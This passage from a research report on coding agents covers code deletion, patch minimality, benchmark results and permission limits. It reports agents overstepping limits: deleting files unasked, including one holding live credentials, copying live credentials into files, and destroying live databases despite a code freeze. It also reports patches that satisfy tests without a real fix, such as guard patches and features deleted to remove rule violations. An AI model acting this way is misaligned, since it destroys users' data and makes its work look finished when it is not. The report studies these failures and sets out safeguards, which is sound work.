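Searching in the wrong place explains only part of the gap. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of all the deleted lines and the right function, class or module for 68% to 74%, but they removed only 45% to 52% of the lines themselves.

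### Guard patches

A guard patch keeps the old logic and adds a condition or bypass around it. Suppose that the shop's checkout, with patch A applied, still contains a line from the days when all prices were in whole euros:

```python
def total(prices, coupon):
    s = sum(prices)
    s = int(s)
    if coupon:
        s -= discount(s, coupon)
    return s
```

The function `int` drops the cents. A customer with a 12.50-euro basket and the coupon TEN gets a total of 10.80 euros instead of 11.25, and someone reports it. The developers delete the obsolete line:

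```diff
     s = sum(prices)
-    s = int(s)
     if coupon:
```

A guard patch deals with the reported case first and leaves the line where it is:

```diff
     s = sum(prices)
+    if coupon:
+        return s - discount(s, coupon)
     s = int(s)
     if coupon:
```

Both patches charge 11.25 euros for the reported order, and both pass the shop's older tests, which use only whole-euro prices. But with the guard patch, a 12.50-euro basket without a coupon still costs 12 euros. The guard patch also makes the original `if coupon:` block unreachable, which the next maintainer has to work out.

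Ebrahimi and colleagues, who call this pattern "Guard-and-Go", had a language model classify 2,358 patches from the five submissions. The model had to quote lines from the patches as evidence, and the researchers rejected labels whose quotations they could not find. Of the 1,703 patches that passed the tests, 494 (29.0%) were guard patches. Guard patches passed the tests 72.2% of the time, compared with 85.2% for patches that removed or replaced most of the old logic.

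The researchers sorted 550 of the guard patches, passing and failing, into ten forms. In the most common form, at 40%, new code handles the reported input and the old logic still runs for everything else, as in the shop example. Other guard patches return a default value when something is missing, catch an error that the old code raises, or correct a wrong result after the old code produces it.

Guard patches tend to be longer than the developers' repairs, but this varies by model. Among passing guard patches, 97.8% of GLM-4.6's were longer, compared with 33.0% of Opus 4.5's.

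A search for unneeded edits can miss a guard patch. Goel and colleagues decide whether each block of a patch is needed by reverting it and rerunning the tests. In the shop, reverting the two added lines would bring back the reported fault, so the method would count them as needed. It does catch guards that have no effect. These and duplicate checks made up about 11% of the unneeded code they probed.

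### Tests that check for removal

To see how many accepted patches had kept the old code, Ebrahimi and colleagues added removal checks to 34 SWE-bench Verified problems where deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' patch. A check reads the source file without running the program and fails if a chosen piece of code is still there. In the shop example, it would fail if the line `s = int(s)` still appeared in `total`. The researchers confirmed that every check failed on the original code and passed on the developers' version.

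GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were then used to generate new patches. Of 136 attempts, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% also passed the removal check. Each model's pass rate fell by 18 to 24 percentage points. About a third of the patches that passed the original tests had kept the code that should have been removed.

These patches are not necessarily wrong, because, as Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, another repair may keep the code and still do everything the issue asks for. Existing tests already covered 24 of the 63 candidate deletions, and the researchers took their 34 problems from the other 39. The results therefore show what can go undetected when tests don't check for a removal, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens across the benchmark.

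If the old code still affects a result, an ordinary test is usually better for a maintainer than a source check. A test that `total([12.50], None)` returns 12.50 would fail on the guard patch and pass on any repair that keeps the cents. A source check could reject a valid repair, and it would pass a patch that renamed the variable but still dropped the cents. A source check is more useful for code that no longer affects any result, such as the unreachable `if coupon:` block.

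### CanItDelete

A model repairing a SWE-bench problem has to find the fault, choose a repair and often write new code, so it can miss a deletion for several reasons. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a second benchmark, CanItDelete, in which deleting code is the whole task. Its 200 tasks come from commits to popular Python and JavaScript projects. For each task, the model receives one complete file and a short request.

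The researchers picked hard cases from about 79,000 deletion-only edits, favouring long files and deletions spread over several places. The median file has 1,551 lines, of which the model has to remove 34 in four places, and the median request is eight words long. A program compares the output with the developers' version. The model succeeds only if all the required code is gone and the rest still works as before. Commenting code out doesn't count as removing it.

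The last two columns below are approximate shares of all tasks, calculated from the published breakdown of each model's failures. A few tasks failed in other ways.

| Model | Succeeds | Leaves required code behind | Removes it all but deletes too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 10% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67% | 19% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67% | 18% | 13% |
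| GLM-5.2 | 66% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 24% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 48% | 33% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46% | 37% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 57% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 54% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 76% | 7% |

In 69.8% of all failures, the model left behind code it should have removed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, however, more often removed that code but damaged something else. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of tasks in which the model left such code behind fell from 114 to 20, while the number in which it removed the code but made another invalid change rose from 14 to 32.

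To find out what the models were missing, the researchers gave five of them increasing amounts of help:

1. The request alone.
2. An added instruction to remove the code completely, without guards, fallbacks or replacement code.
3. The functions or regions that contain the code, as well.
4. The exact lines to delete, with an instruction to preserve everything else.

| Model | Request alone | Told to remove completely | Given the regions | Given the exact lines |
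|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 cover the 173 tasks for which it returned a usable answer at every level.

Telling the models to delete the code completely made almost no difference, so misunderstanding the request was not the main problem. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped every model, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks. In 3.0% of tasks, it left behind code it should have deleted. In the other 16.5%, it removed the target but also made an invalid edit, mostly by deleting past the marked lines or adding code.

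Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that models can delete code but lack control over where to stop. Some failures at the first three levels may also come from the requests, since eight words may not be enough to specify which of several related lines to delete. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a language model, and then a member of their team, check that each deletion could be worked out from the request and the file.

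*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that it is hard to guess how much code to delete. In the study, agents worked on 387 cases in which developers had removed or replaced logging code, which records what a program does while it runs. Nearly all the outputs were valid, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone. Agents both missed removals and made extra ones.

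The developers' commit messages and discussions helped the agents most, improving the match by about 9% to 11%. In one case, vLLM users complained that two statements still logged requests after they had turned request logging off. Someone who knows this can see that only those two statements need to be removed. A commit message written for the actual change can reveal part of the answer, so the gain may be smaller when an agent has only the original complaint.

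### A training pilot

Models may avoid deleting code partly because they see too few examples of deletion in training. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on their usual code data and one on the same data plus 12,821 deletion examples, which made up about 0.7% of the total.

On CanItDelete, the added examples raised the success rate from 6.5% to 13.7%. The model left behind code it should have deleted in 66.5% of tasks, down from 80.4%, but it deleted too much in 16.8%, up from 10.6%.

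The model's score on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 25.4% to 30.7%, while its scores on two other code-editing benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. The researchers attribute the SWE-bench gain to deletion, since most SWE-bench problems require deleting some code. But 2,821 of the added examples were repairs spanning several files of a project, and training on those could also have helped. The pilot covers one small model, and the researchers do not report how much its scores varied between runs.

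### Why agents keep code in some settings and delete it in others

Recent models readily delete code under other conditions. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature to an open-source project. For example, a data-handling module might import code from the web layer, which the project forbids. An agent working alone had to review each pull request and fix any problems it introduced.

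Claude Fable 5.1 removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, typically by deleting a file that the pull request had added. Sonnet 5.5 removed it in 31 runs and Haiku 4.5 in 13. Fable would have scored 80% if runs were judged only on whether the violation was gone, but it fixed the violation and kept the feature in only 45% of runs.

Wynter then gave the agents findings from a checker that located each violation. With these findings alone, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs and Sonnet in 29. When the checker also reported deleted files, the numbers fell to 0 and 2. Wynter's company sells the checker and her team wrote the scoring program, so an independent replication would be valuable.

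No experiment has tested the same models in all of these settings, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference. Three differences between the settings probably matter.

Wynter's experiment with the deletion report gives direct evidence that what the oracle accepts matters. Without that report, nothing in the agent's feedback required it to keep the new feature, much as the tests accepted deletions made by the repair tool Kali. In SWE-bench problems, the code to be removed is usually established code covered by regression tests. Deleting it may break one of those tests, while adding a guard fixes the reported case, and no test checks whether the old code is gone. An agent that makes the easiest change that passes would therefore delete code in Wynter's setting and add a guard in SWE-bench.

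In some tasks, it is also clearer which code to delete. An agent can delete a newly added file without deciding where to stop, but in a CanItDelete task the code to remove is scattered over several places in a long file. Giving models the exact lines nearly eliminated leftover code for four of the five, which fits the explanation that unclear boundaries make deletion harder.

Finally, the studies and the reported incidents concern different actions. Deletion recall counts lines in source files, where every removal is a separate edit. In the reported incidents, a single command destroyed a database or thousands of files. An agent can be too cautious about removing an obsolete line and still run a command like that, so low recall is no evidence that it is safe to give the agent access to live data.

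### Judging a proposed deletion

Keeping obsolete code can also cause problems. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) cites experiments in which dead code made programs harder to understand, and harder to maintain for developers unfamiliar with the programs. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* says that code behind an obsolete feature flag (a setting that turns a feature on or off) can run unexpectedly if the system that manages the flags fails.

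Automatic tools can remove some of it safely. Linters, which inspect code without running it, delete only what they can prove unnecessary, according to *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026). In its tests on short programs, 61 of the 89 deletions accepted from the best such method were unused imports. Deleting a condition or a feature takes more investigation:

1. Find everything that uses the code, before making any edit. The order matters because patch C, which removed the shop's discounts, also removed the only call to `discount`. A search afterwards would find no callers and make the deletion look harmless. The search should include dynamic calls, in which the program chooses the code to run while it is running. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) gives the example of a table that links the address `/photos/` to the code for that page. The programming language alone can't show whether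 anyone still visits the page, so Meta also uses records from live systems and searches for names as plain text. Wrong deletions have still reached its live systems.

2. Check whether real users run it. At Google, Norman (2023) describes a tool that looks for programs nobody has run for a long time. It ignores test runs, because a test keeps running a library even if no program needs it any more. Missing records are weak evidence, since some programs run where Google can't log them and others exist only as examples.

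3. Read the commit that introduced the code, and any discussion around it. If the commit for `s = int(s)` says that the shop priced everything in whole euros, the line is obsolete. If it says that an accounting system accepts only whole euros, deleting the line could break that system.

4. Look for configuration and outside users. Search settings, scheduled jobs and other projects for the name. Google, in its guidance on retiring old systems, warns that the more users a system has, the likelier it is that some use it in unforeseen ways. Its teams often announce planned outages of increasing length before a removal, to discover who still depends on the system. A smaller project could turn the feature off for one release before deleting it.

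5. State in one sentence what behaviour will end. For the line with `int`, this is "totals no longer lose their cents". For patch B it is "coupons no longer reduce the price", which nobody requested. Add a test for the behaviour that should end and another for the nearest behaviour that should survive, such as a valid coupon.

6. Make the deletion a separate commit, so that a maintainer can review or undo it independently of other changes. If deleting the code is itself the repair, keep any further tidying out of that commit. Back up any data or uncommitted files before deleting them.

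Human programmers can also misjudge whether code is needed, as *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) shows. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, wanted to silence warnings about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The warnings pointed to two nearly identical lines. One was already known to be unnecessary, so the other looked unnecessary too, but it supplied the random number generator with its unpredictable input.

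The maintainer knew that he didn't understand the code and asked about it on the OpenSSL mailing list. His message quoted the lines but did not name the functions they were in, and two people replied in favour of removing them. He removed them, and for almost two years nobody noticed that Debian systems could generate only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers.

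Cox could not think of a test within a single run of the program that would have caught the fault, because each sequence of numbers still looked random on its own. He thinks an OpenSSL developer would probably have spotted the mistake in a proper review of the diff.

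## Limiting what the agent may change

A maintainer can ask an agent to keep a repair small, or can restrict its tools and permissions so that it cannot change much else. Permissions are the stronger limit, because the agent may not follow a request but cannot change a file it has no permission to write. Researchers have tested requests much more thoroughly than permissions, though, and some simple requests work well.

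### Asking the model to keep the original code

A preservation instruction is a request in the prompt to change as little of the original code as possible. To measure its effect, Zhu, Lim and Kan gave each model the 400 broken functions in their over-editing benchmark twice, once with the default request and once with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added.

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the added clause cut the average excess edit distance (how much larger the model's edit is than the reference fix) from 0.195 to 0.131. The cognitive complexity that the edits added fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 points on average and improved in 40 of the 50 combinations.

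| Model | Excess, default request | Excess, with the clause | Pass rate, default request | Pass rate, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 | 0.080 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Magistral Medium | 0.224 | 0.207 | 76.8% | 72.8% |
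| Mistral Medium | 0.132 | 0.119 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507 version) | 0.304 | 0.296 | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |

The clause barely changed the amount of excess editing by the last four models in the table. Opus 4.7 had little excess to remove, while Qwen3-235B had a lot and nearly all of it remained. Magistral Medium also passed fewer tests with the clause. The choice of model can matter more than the wording, since GPT-5.5 with the clause still had about twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it.

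Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried other wordings on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

| Request | Excess edit distance | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The pass rates are too close to rank the wordings, since two percentage points is only eight tasks. The differences in edit size are much larger, and the three-line limit produced the smallest edits.

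That limit was safe on this benchmark because no reference repair touches more than two lines. In a real project, it could exclude the right repair. If the shop looks up coupons in four places, fixing the crash everywhere means editing four lines, and an agent limited to three would have to leave one lookup broken or find a workaround. It would be safer to ask for "the smallest patch that removes the cause everywhere it occurs", although nobody tested that request in this experiment.

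The functions were also short, averaging about ten lines, and the models returned them as text without using tools. Even under these conditions, asking for a small edit doesn't guarantee one. For instance, GPT-5.1-Codex had low edit precision on the Precise Debugging Benchmark, although the prompt asked for minimal edits.

### Locating the fault before editing

Asking a model to "locate, then fix" a bug still leaves it free to edit anywhere. A stricter design chooses the faulty lines first and lets the repair step change only those. The research system Agentless locates the fault before writing a repair. AdaPatcher, a repair system from 2025, combines localisation with preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhu, Lim and Kan compared only AdaPatcher's style of training with their own, so their results do not show how much the localisation contributes.

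Any such design depends on finding the right lines. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately, without requiring a patch, on 848 issues from 203 open-source projects. An agent received an issue and a repository and returned the five regions of code it considered most relevant, each as a file and a range of lines.

To decide which regions were relevant, the researchers used at least two successful repairs of each issue by strong models. They kept the lines that the models had read in every run. A language model then added a few regions that had been read in only some runs but seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

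Agents usually found the right files, but general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex covered only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*. This gap remained when researchers ran the same agent with six different models.

An agent could cover a small share of the lines in the reference regions and still include the faulty one, so this does not mean that agents miss the faulty line more than 80% of the time. The regions contain everything that successful runs needed to read, an average of 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the developers' patches changed an average of 1.4 files.

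The researchers therefore also measured how the missing lines affected repair. They gave each agent's five regions to the same repair agent, running GPT-5.4, and hid the rest of the project from it.

| Source of the visible code | Issues repaired |
|---|---|
| Reference regions | 59.7% |
| CoSIL, a research system that searches the links between pieces of code | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 48.0% |
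| AutoCodeRover, a research system | 44.7% |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 26.0% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

CoSIL's regions were almost as useful as the reference regions, so a specialised search can find these regions well. The share of issues the repair agent solved was roughly ten percentage points lower with regions from Codex or Claude Code.

The Decoder also describes a test in which the repair agent was given only part of the reference regions. On the easier issues, most repairs failed until more than half of the regions were included. Adding irrelevant code did little harm. This suggests letting an agent read widely and restricting only where it can write.

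Finding the right lines is harder than finding the right file, partly because of the tools agents use. *RepoNav* (2026) points out that an agent that has reached the right file still has to compare several candidate functions. Search tools typically return a flat list of snippets, and an agent using shell commands has to work out the file's structure from their output. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a similar gap between files and lines in their study of deletions.

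Agents may also navigate famous projects more easily than private ones. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed how the projects in SWE-bench Verified were presented without changing what the code did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and more than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the project and locating the relevant code.

None of these experiments measured whether restricting where an agent can edit makes its patches smaller or better. The closest evidence is from the kernel crash experiment, where the agent produced only a slightly higher share of patches equivalent to the developers' when it was told which files they had changed. Restricting the agent to the wrong location is worse than not restricting it, because an agent that cannot edit the code causing the bug can only work around it. A maintainer who restricts an edit to certain lines should let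 the agent stop and request a wider region, with a reason.

### Stating what the agent may touch

An agent with a command line can do harm that no limit on edited lines would prevent, so the request also has to settle which actions are allowed. Qu and colleagues define an out-of-scope action formally. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. For an action *x*, let *W*(*x*) be everything it changes, such as files, running programs or the project's history, and let *R*(*x*) be everything it reads. Let *S* be a list of sensitive items fixed in advance, such as private keys. Then *x* is out of scope if

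*x* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*x*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*x*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅)

Under this definition, an action is a violation if the request did not authorise it and it either changed something or read something sensitive. Looking through ordinary files is never a violation, nor is planning a deletion without carrying it out.

In the cleanup task mentioned at the start, the folder holds five files. Two are junk (`scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`), two belong to the project (`README.md` and `notes.txt`), and `.env.old` contains the only copy of the live system's database address and access key. A casual request to tidy up authorises deleting the junk. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Of the four harnesses tested, three deleted `.env.old`.

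Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios of this kind, each with a way to finish the job without overstepping. They recorded shell commands and the harness's own tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. They then used fixed rules to determine whether the agent had gone too far.

The researchers also tested the effect of stating the scope in the request. For 76 scenarios, they wrote two versions of the prompt, identical except that one contained a passage headed "Scope of consent". Removing the passage raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

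The effect was much weaker in the main set of 500, where the wording, files and traps varied too. There, the rate with no scope information was only 2.6 points higher than with an explicit statement for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 points higher for MiniMax-M2.7, and neither difference was statistically significant. Qu and colleagues regard the result from the 76 hand-picked scenarios as an upper limit. That result was also unstable, as another run of the MiniMax-M2.7 test without the passage gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

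Qu and colleagues worry that a scope statement spoils a benchmark, because the agent can check its actions against the text without working out what the user would want. That isn't a problem for a maintainer. For the coupon crash, a maintainer could write, "Change only `discount` and add one test. Do not delete any file. Ask before running a command that writes outside this folder." This takes a minute to write, and the evidence suggests it helps in at least some situations.

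### Harnesses that ask and harnesses that proceed

The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. OpenHands tends to stop and ask the user whether to continue, while Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI proceed by default. The table shows how often each combination of model and harness overstepped in the 500 scenarios from Qu and colleagues.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
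|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |

Asking did not clearly lower the completion rate. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the other three, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

Qu and colleagues ran the agents with permission gates disabled, so users who keep approval prompts on may see fewer violations. The automatic rules were also somewhat strict. Human reviewers agreed with the rules on 19 of the 25 runs they flagged in a sample of 50, and all the disagreements concerned one type of scenario.

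OpenHands was not better in every category, either. In a repeat of the experiment, it overstepped in 20% of cleanup runs, compared with 8% for Claude Code. These figures come from only about 50 OpenHands runs with two models and 25 Claude Code runs with one. The difference still matters because cleanup is the category closest to the deletions maintainers fear most.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), casts further doubt on the ranking of harnesses. It ran four harnesses with five models each, 500 times per pair. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

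In one scenario, the user asked for a database migration script and did not give permission to use the live system's credentials. All four agents shown in the paper's example opened a settings file and copied those credentials into files on disk. A carefully written script would have referred to the credentials only by name.

The 19.51% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because SNARE's sampling method learns which kinds of scenario make them overstep and runs more of those. It also adds text or files that encourage overstepping. OpenHands may have done worse than before because the scenarios and most of the models were different, or because SNARE also counts any file that an agent adds or deletes without being asked.

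The harness matters a great deal in both studies, however. In SNARE it accounted for 56% of the variation between pairs, the model for 21%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 23%. A team that switches harnesses should therefore test again, even if it keeps the same model.

### Restricting tools and permissions

A harness can also change what an agent is able to do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured violations on about 7,400 tasks built from 115 open-source projects. The tasks include completing a function, moving a function to another file, deleting a file, and running or testing a function. A repair agent does most of these things while fixing a bug, though none of the tasks is itself a bug repair.

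The researchers compared the project's files before and after each run to count unrequested deletions and edits. Each agent deleted files unasked in at most 0.5% of function-completion tasks, but in 3.5% to 24.0% of file-management tasks, with Claude Code at 12.0%. Some of these deletions happened because the agent misidentified the file it was supposed to delete. In one task, agents had to find and remove a file that didn't belong in its folder, and those that had not checked which files depended on each other removed the wrong one.

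Unrequested edits were most common when the task required no edits. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed existing files in 30.0% of tasks that asked it only to run or test a function. The researchers attribute these changes partly to the agent's file tool, which combines reading and writing, so the agent can write even during a read-only task.

They then tried several remedies. One was to add permission rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files and surrounding code first. Another was to provide five narrow tools: two trace which pieces of code use each other, one extracts a snippet, one modifies code in place and one removes a function safely. Their full system, CODE-KIT, uses a second model to pick the rules and tools that suit each task. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the smolagents harness first and OpenHands second.

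| Setup | Average violation rate | Edits files unasked | Deletes files unasked | Fails the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 12.8% / 18.2% | 5.3% / 15.2% | 3.3% / 7.0% | 32.1% / 40.1% |
| Rules in the prompt | 13.0% / 17.0% | 4.8% / 10.7% | 5.0% / 4.5% | 44.0% / 46.9% |
| All five tools | 10.5% / 15.8% | 0.8% / 11.8% | 3.2% / 5.7% | 52.6% / 38.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% / 12.3% | 1.7% / 10.1% | 2.5% / 4.4% | 23.9% / 24.8% |

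CODE-KIT cut the average violation rate by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. The average covers 11 measures, including failing the task and reading the wrong files. In smolagents, better reading accounts for over 40% of the improvement. Unrequested deletions, which were already rarer, fell by only 0.8 percentage points in smolagents and 2.6 in OpenHands.

CODE-KIT also does not lock anything. In OpenHands, the ordinary file editor and the shell remain available alongside the new tools, and agents sometimes used the editor or shell to make unrequested changes. Do and colleagues conclude that a harness needs to enforce the same permissions across all its tools.

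They also tested Progent, which enforces limits by blocking forbidden actions while the agent is running. With Progent, unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, fell from 6.5% to 2.5% of tasks in smolagents and from 26.2% to 12.2% in OpenHands. The researchers caution that these figures are not directly comparable with the others, because Progent stops such actions. The share of failed tasks also fell, slightly in smolagents and by about ten percentage points in OpenHands, so the hard limits did not prevent the agents from doing their work. However, a language model judged those failures, and it agreed with human reviewers only 72% of the time.

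Do and colleagues argue that better prompting could not resolve the violations, because agents misuse their tools even when the prompt tells them how to behave. This seems to contradict the success of the preservation instruction. The choice of model does not explain the difference, since the instruction also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess edit distance, from 0.252 to 0.183.

Zhu, Lim and Kan added one concrete request to a task with a single short function, and the model could comply by returning less new code. In the other experiment, the permission rules covered a range of behaviour across a whole project, and the agent had to keep applying them through many steps. CODE-KIT also contains written rules, and its results do not separate the effect of those rules from the effect of choosing fewer tools.

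The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Do and colleagues make. A well-chosen sentence in the prompt can reduce overreach, as the "abstain or fix" prompt also did for bugs that were already fixed, but it cannot prevent it entirely. PocketOS had written safety rules and Replit's user had declared a code freeze, and both lost their live databases. Where a mistake would do serious damage, a maintainer needs a limit that still holds when the model doesn't follow the prompt.

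### Limiting the damage

Some precautions reduce the harm an overreaching agent can do without changing its behaviour. The studies above tested permission systems and narrower tools, and Wynter found that agents removed far fewer features when a checker reported deleted files. The measures below are ordinary engineering practices that those experiments did not test on coding agents, but the reported incidents show how several of them could help.

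- **A separate branch or copy.** The agent works on its own version of the project, and a person decides what to merge. This protects the main version of the code but not databases or files elsewhere on the computer.
- **Protected paths.** The operating system refuses writes to chosen files, such as deployment settings. A rule in the editor alone is not enough if the agent can also use the shell.
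- **Read-only tests.** The agent cannot make a failing test pass by weakening it. It should still be able to add a new test in another folder and to report that an existing test looks wrong, since the test is sometimes what needs fixing.
- **No live credentials.** An agent cannot delete a live database that it has no means of reaching. This has to include keys left in unrelated files, like the one that PocketOS's agent used.
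- **A limit on deleted lines.** Going over the limit should pause the work for review, because some good repairs delete a lot. A limit of a few hundred lines would have flagged the pull request that removed 28,745, but it would never catch a one-line patch that turns off all discounts.
- **Tested backups.** Backups should be somewhere the agent's credentials cannot reach, unlike the ones that PocketOS lost along with its database. Restoring a backup from time to time is the only way to know that it works.

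A maintainer can set up several of these limits with a few commands. The example uses Docker, which runs programs in containers, isolated environments where they can access only the folders they are given. `shop` is the project, and `coding-agent` stands for a container image with the harness installed.

```sh
git clone --no-hardlinks shop repair
git -C repair switch -c fix-coupon
docker run --rm -it \
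  -v "$PWD/repair:/work" \
  -v "$PWD/repair/tests:/work/tests:ro" \
  coding-agent
```

The first two commands copy the project and start a new branch in the copy. The copy contains only committed files, so it leaves out a forgotten password file like `.env.old` unless someone committed it. The last command gives the agent the copy but makes the `tests` folder read-only (`ro`). The agent still needs a network connection to reach its model, so the container does not stop it from using a key it finds in the committed code.

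After the run, `git -C repair diff --stat main` shows how many lines changed in each tracked file, if the original branch is called `main`. Adding `--diff-filter=D` limits the list to deleted files, and for the coupon crash that list should be empty.

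## Trimming a finished patch

An agent that stays within its limits can still return a patch that changes more than the repair needs. A maintainer can trim the patch by removing changes and rerunning the tests. Other options are to search for the smallest repair from the start or to have a second model rewrite the patch more briefly.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging automates the process of taking changes out. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed it in the late 1990s to find which of many changes had broken a program. For a patch that passes its tests, it works like this:

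1. Divide the patch into pieces, such as one per changed line or statement, and sort the pieces into two groups.
2. Apply each group alone to the original program and run the tests. If they pass, discard everything outside that group and start again with what is left.
3. If neither group passes alone, split the pieces into smaller groups. Try each group alone, then try leaving out one group at a time. Whenever the tests pass, discard the pieces that were not applied.
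4. Stop when every group is a single piece and the tests fail whichever piece you leave out.

Write *C* ⊕ *E* for the program *C* with the edits *E* applied, and *F*<sub>U</sub> again for the test suite's verdict. The process ends with a set *E* for which

*F*<sub>U</sub>(*C* ⊕ *E*) = 1, and *F*<sub>U</sub>(*C* ⊕ (*E* without *e*)) = 0 for every piece *e* in *E*

Such a set is called one-minimal. It may not be the smallest possible set, because two pieces that can only be removed together will both stay if the process never tests removing them as a pair.

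Trying every combination of changes would find the smallest set that still fixes the bug, but this is practical only for tiny patches. When Zhu, Chai and colleagues built their multi-line faults, they tried every partial fix and kept a fault only if all of them failed. Their faults had at most four lines, so each had at most 14 partial fixes. A 12-line patch has 4,094, and a 60-line patch has more than a billion billion. Delta debugging needs far fewer runs, although in the worst case the number of runs grows with the square of the number of pieces in the patch.

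GenProg used delta debugging as its last step. Before trimming the patch this way, it expressed the patch as edits to the program's syntax tree, which represents how statements and expressions nest, because applying only part of a line-based patch often produces an invalid program.

### Trimming the coupon patches

Patch D for the shop's checkout contains the correct one-line fix and eleven added lines of checks and logging. Number its edited lines 1 to 12, and suppose that the fix is line 4, that no other line prevents the crash, and that the lines don't depend on each other. Delta debugging then needs four runs of the tests:

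| Run | Lines applied | Tests | Lines still in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | Pass | 1–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | Fail | 1–6 |
| 3 | 4–6 | Pass | 4–6 |
| 4 | 4 | Pass | 4 |

The result is patch A, the repair the shop needs.

Patch C deletes the table of coupons (line 1), the `discount` function (lines 2 and 3) and the `if` block that applies the discount (lines 6 and 7). Trimming this patch means restoring deleted code. The tests pass with the table and the function restored, but restoring the `if` block brings back the crash. The trimmed patch therefore deletes only lines 6 and 7, which still stops the program from applying discounts. The mistake is easier to catch, though, because a reviewer can now see a `discount` function that nothing calls.

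This works because each piece is a whole statement or function. If the pieces were single lines, the process could get stuck with lines 2, 3, 6 and 7 deleted. Line 2 is a function's header and line 3 is its body, so restoring either one alone produces code that doesn't run. The tests then fail, and both lines stay deleted.

Trimming can also turn a correct patch into a wrong one. Suppose a correct patch deletes the old `if` block and adds a new one that applies the discount only to coupons in the table. The shop's three tests pass even without the new block, since none of them requires a discount. If the deletion and the addition are separate pieces, delta debugging keeps the deletion and removes the new block. A patch that fixes the same coupon lookup in the checkout, receipts and refunds would lose two of its three fixes if only the checkout has a test.

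Before trimming a patch, a maintainer should therefore add tests for the behaviour that has to survive. If a test checks that a 30-euro basket costs 27 euros with the coupon TEN, the new `if` block stays, and patch C fails before trimming begins. The maintainer should leave new tests and documentation out of the trimming, because the program passes without them and delta debugging would remove them all. Reading the discarded pieces is also worthwhile, since one may be a useful fix that has no test.

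### Searching for the smallest repair from the start

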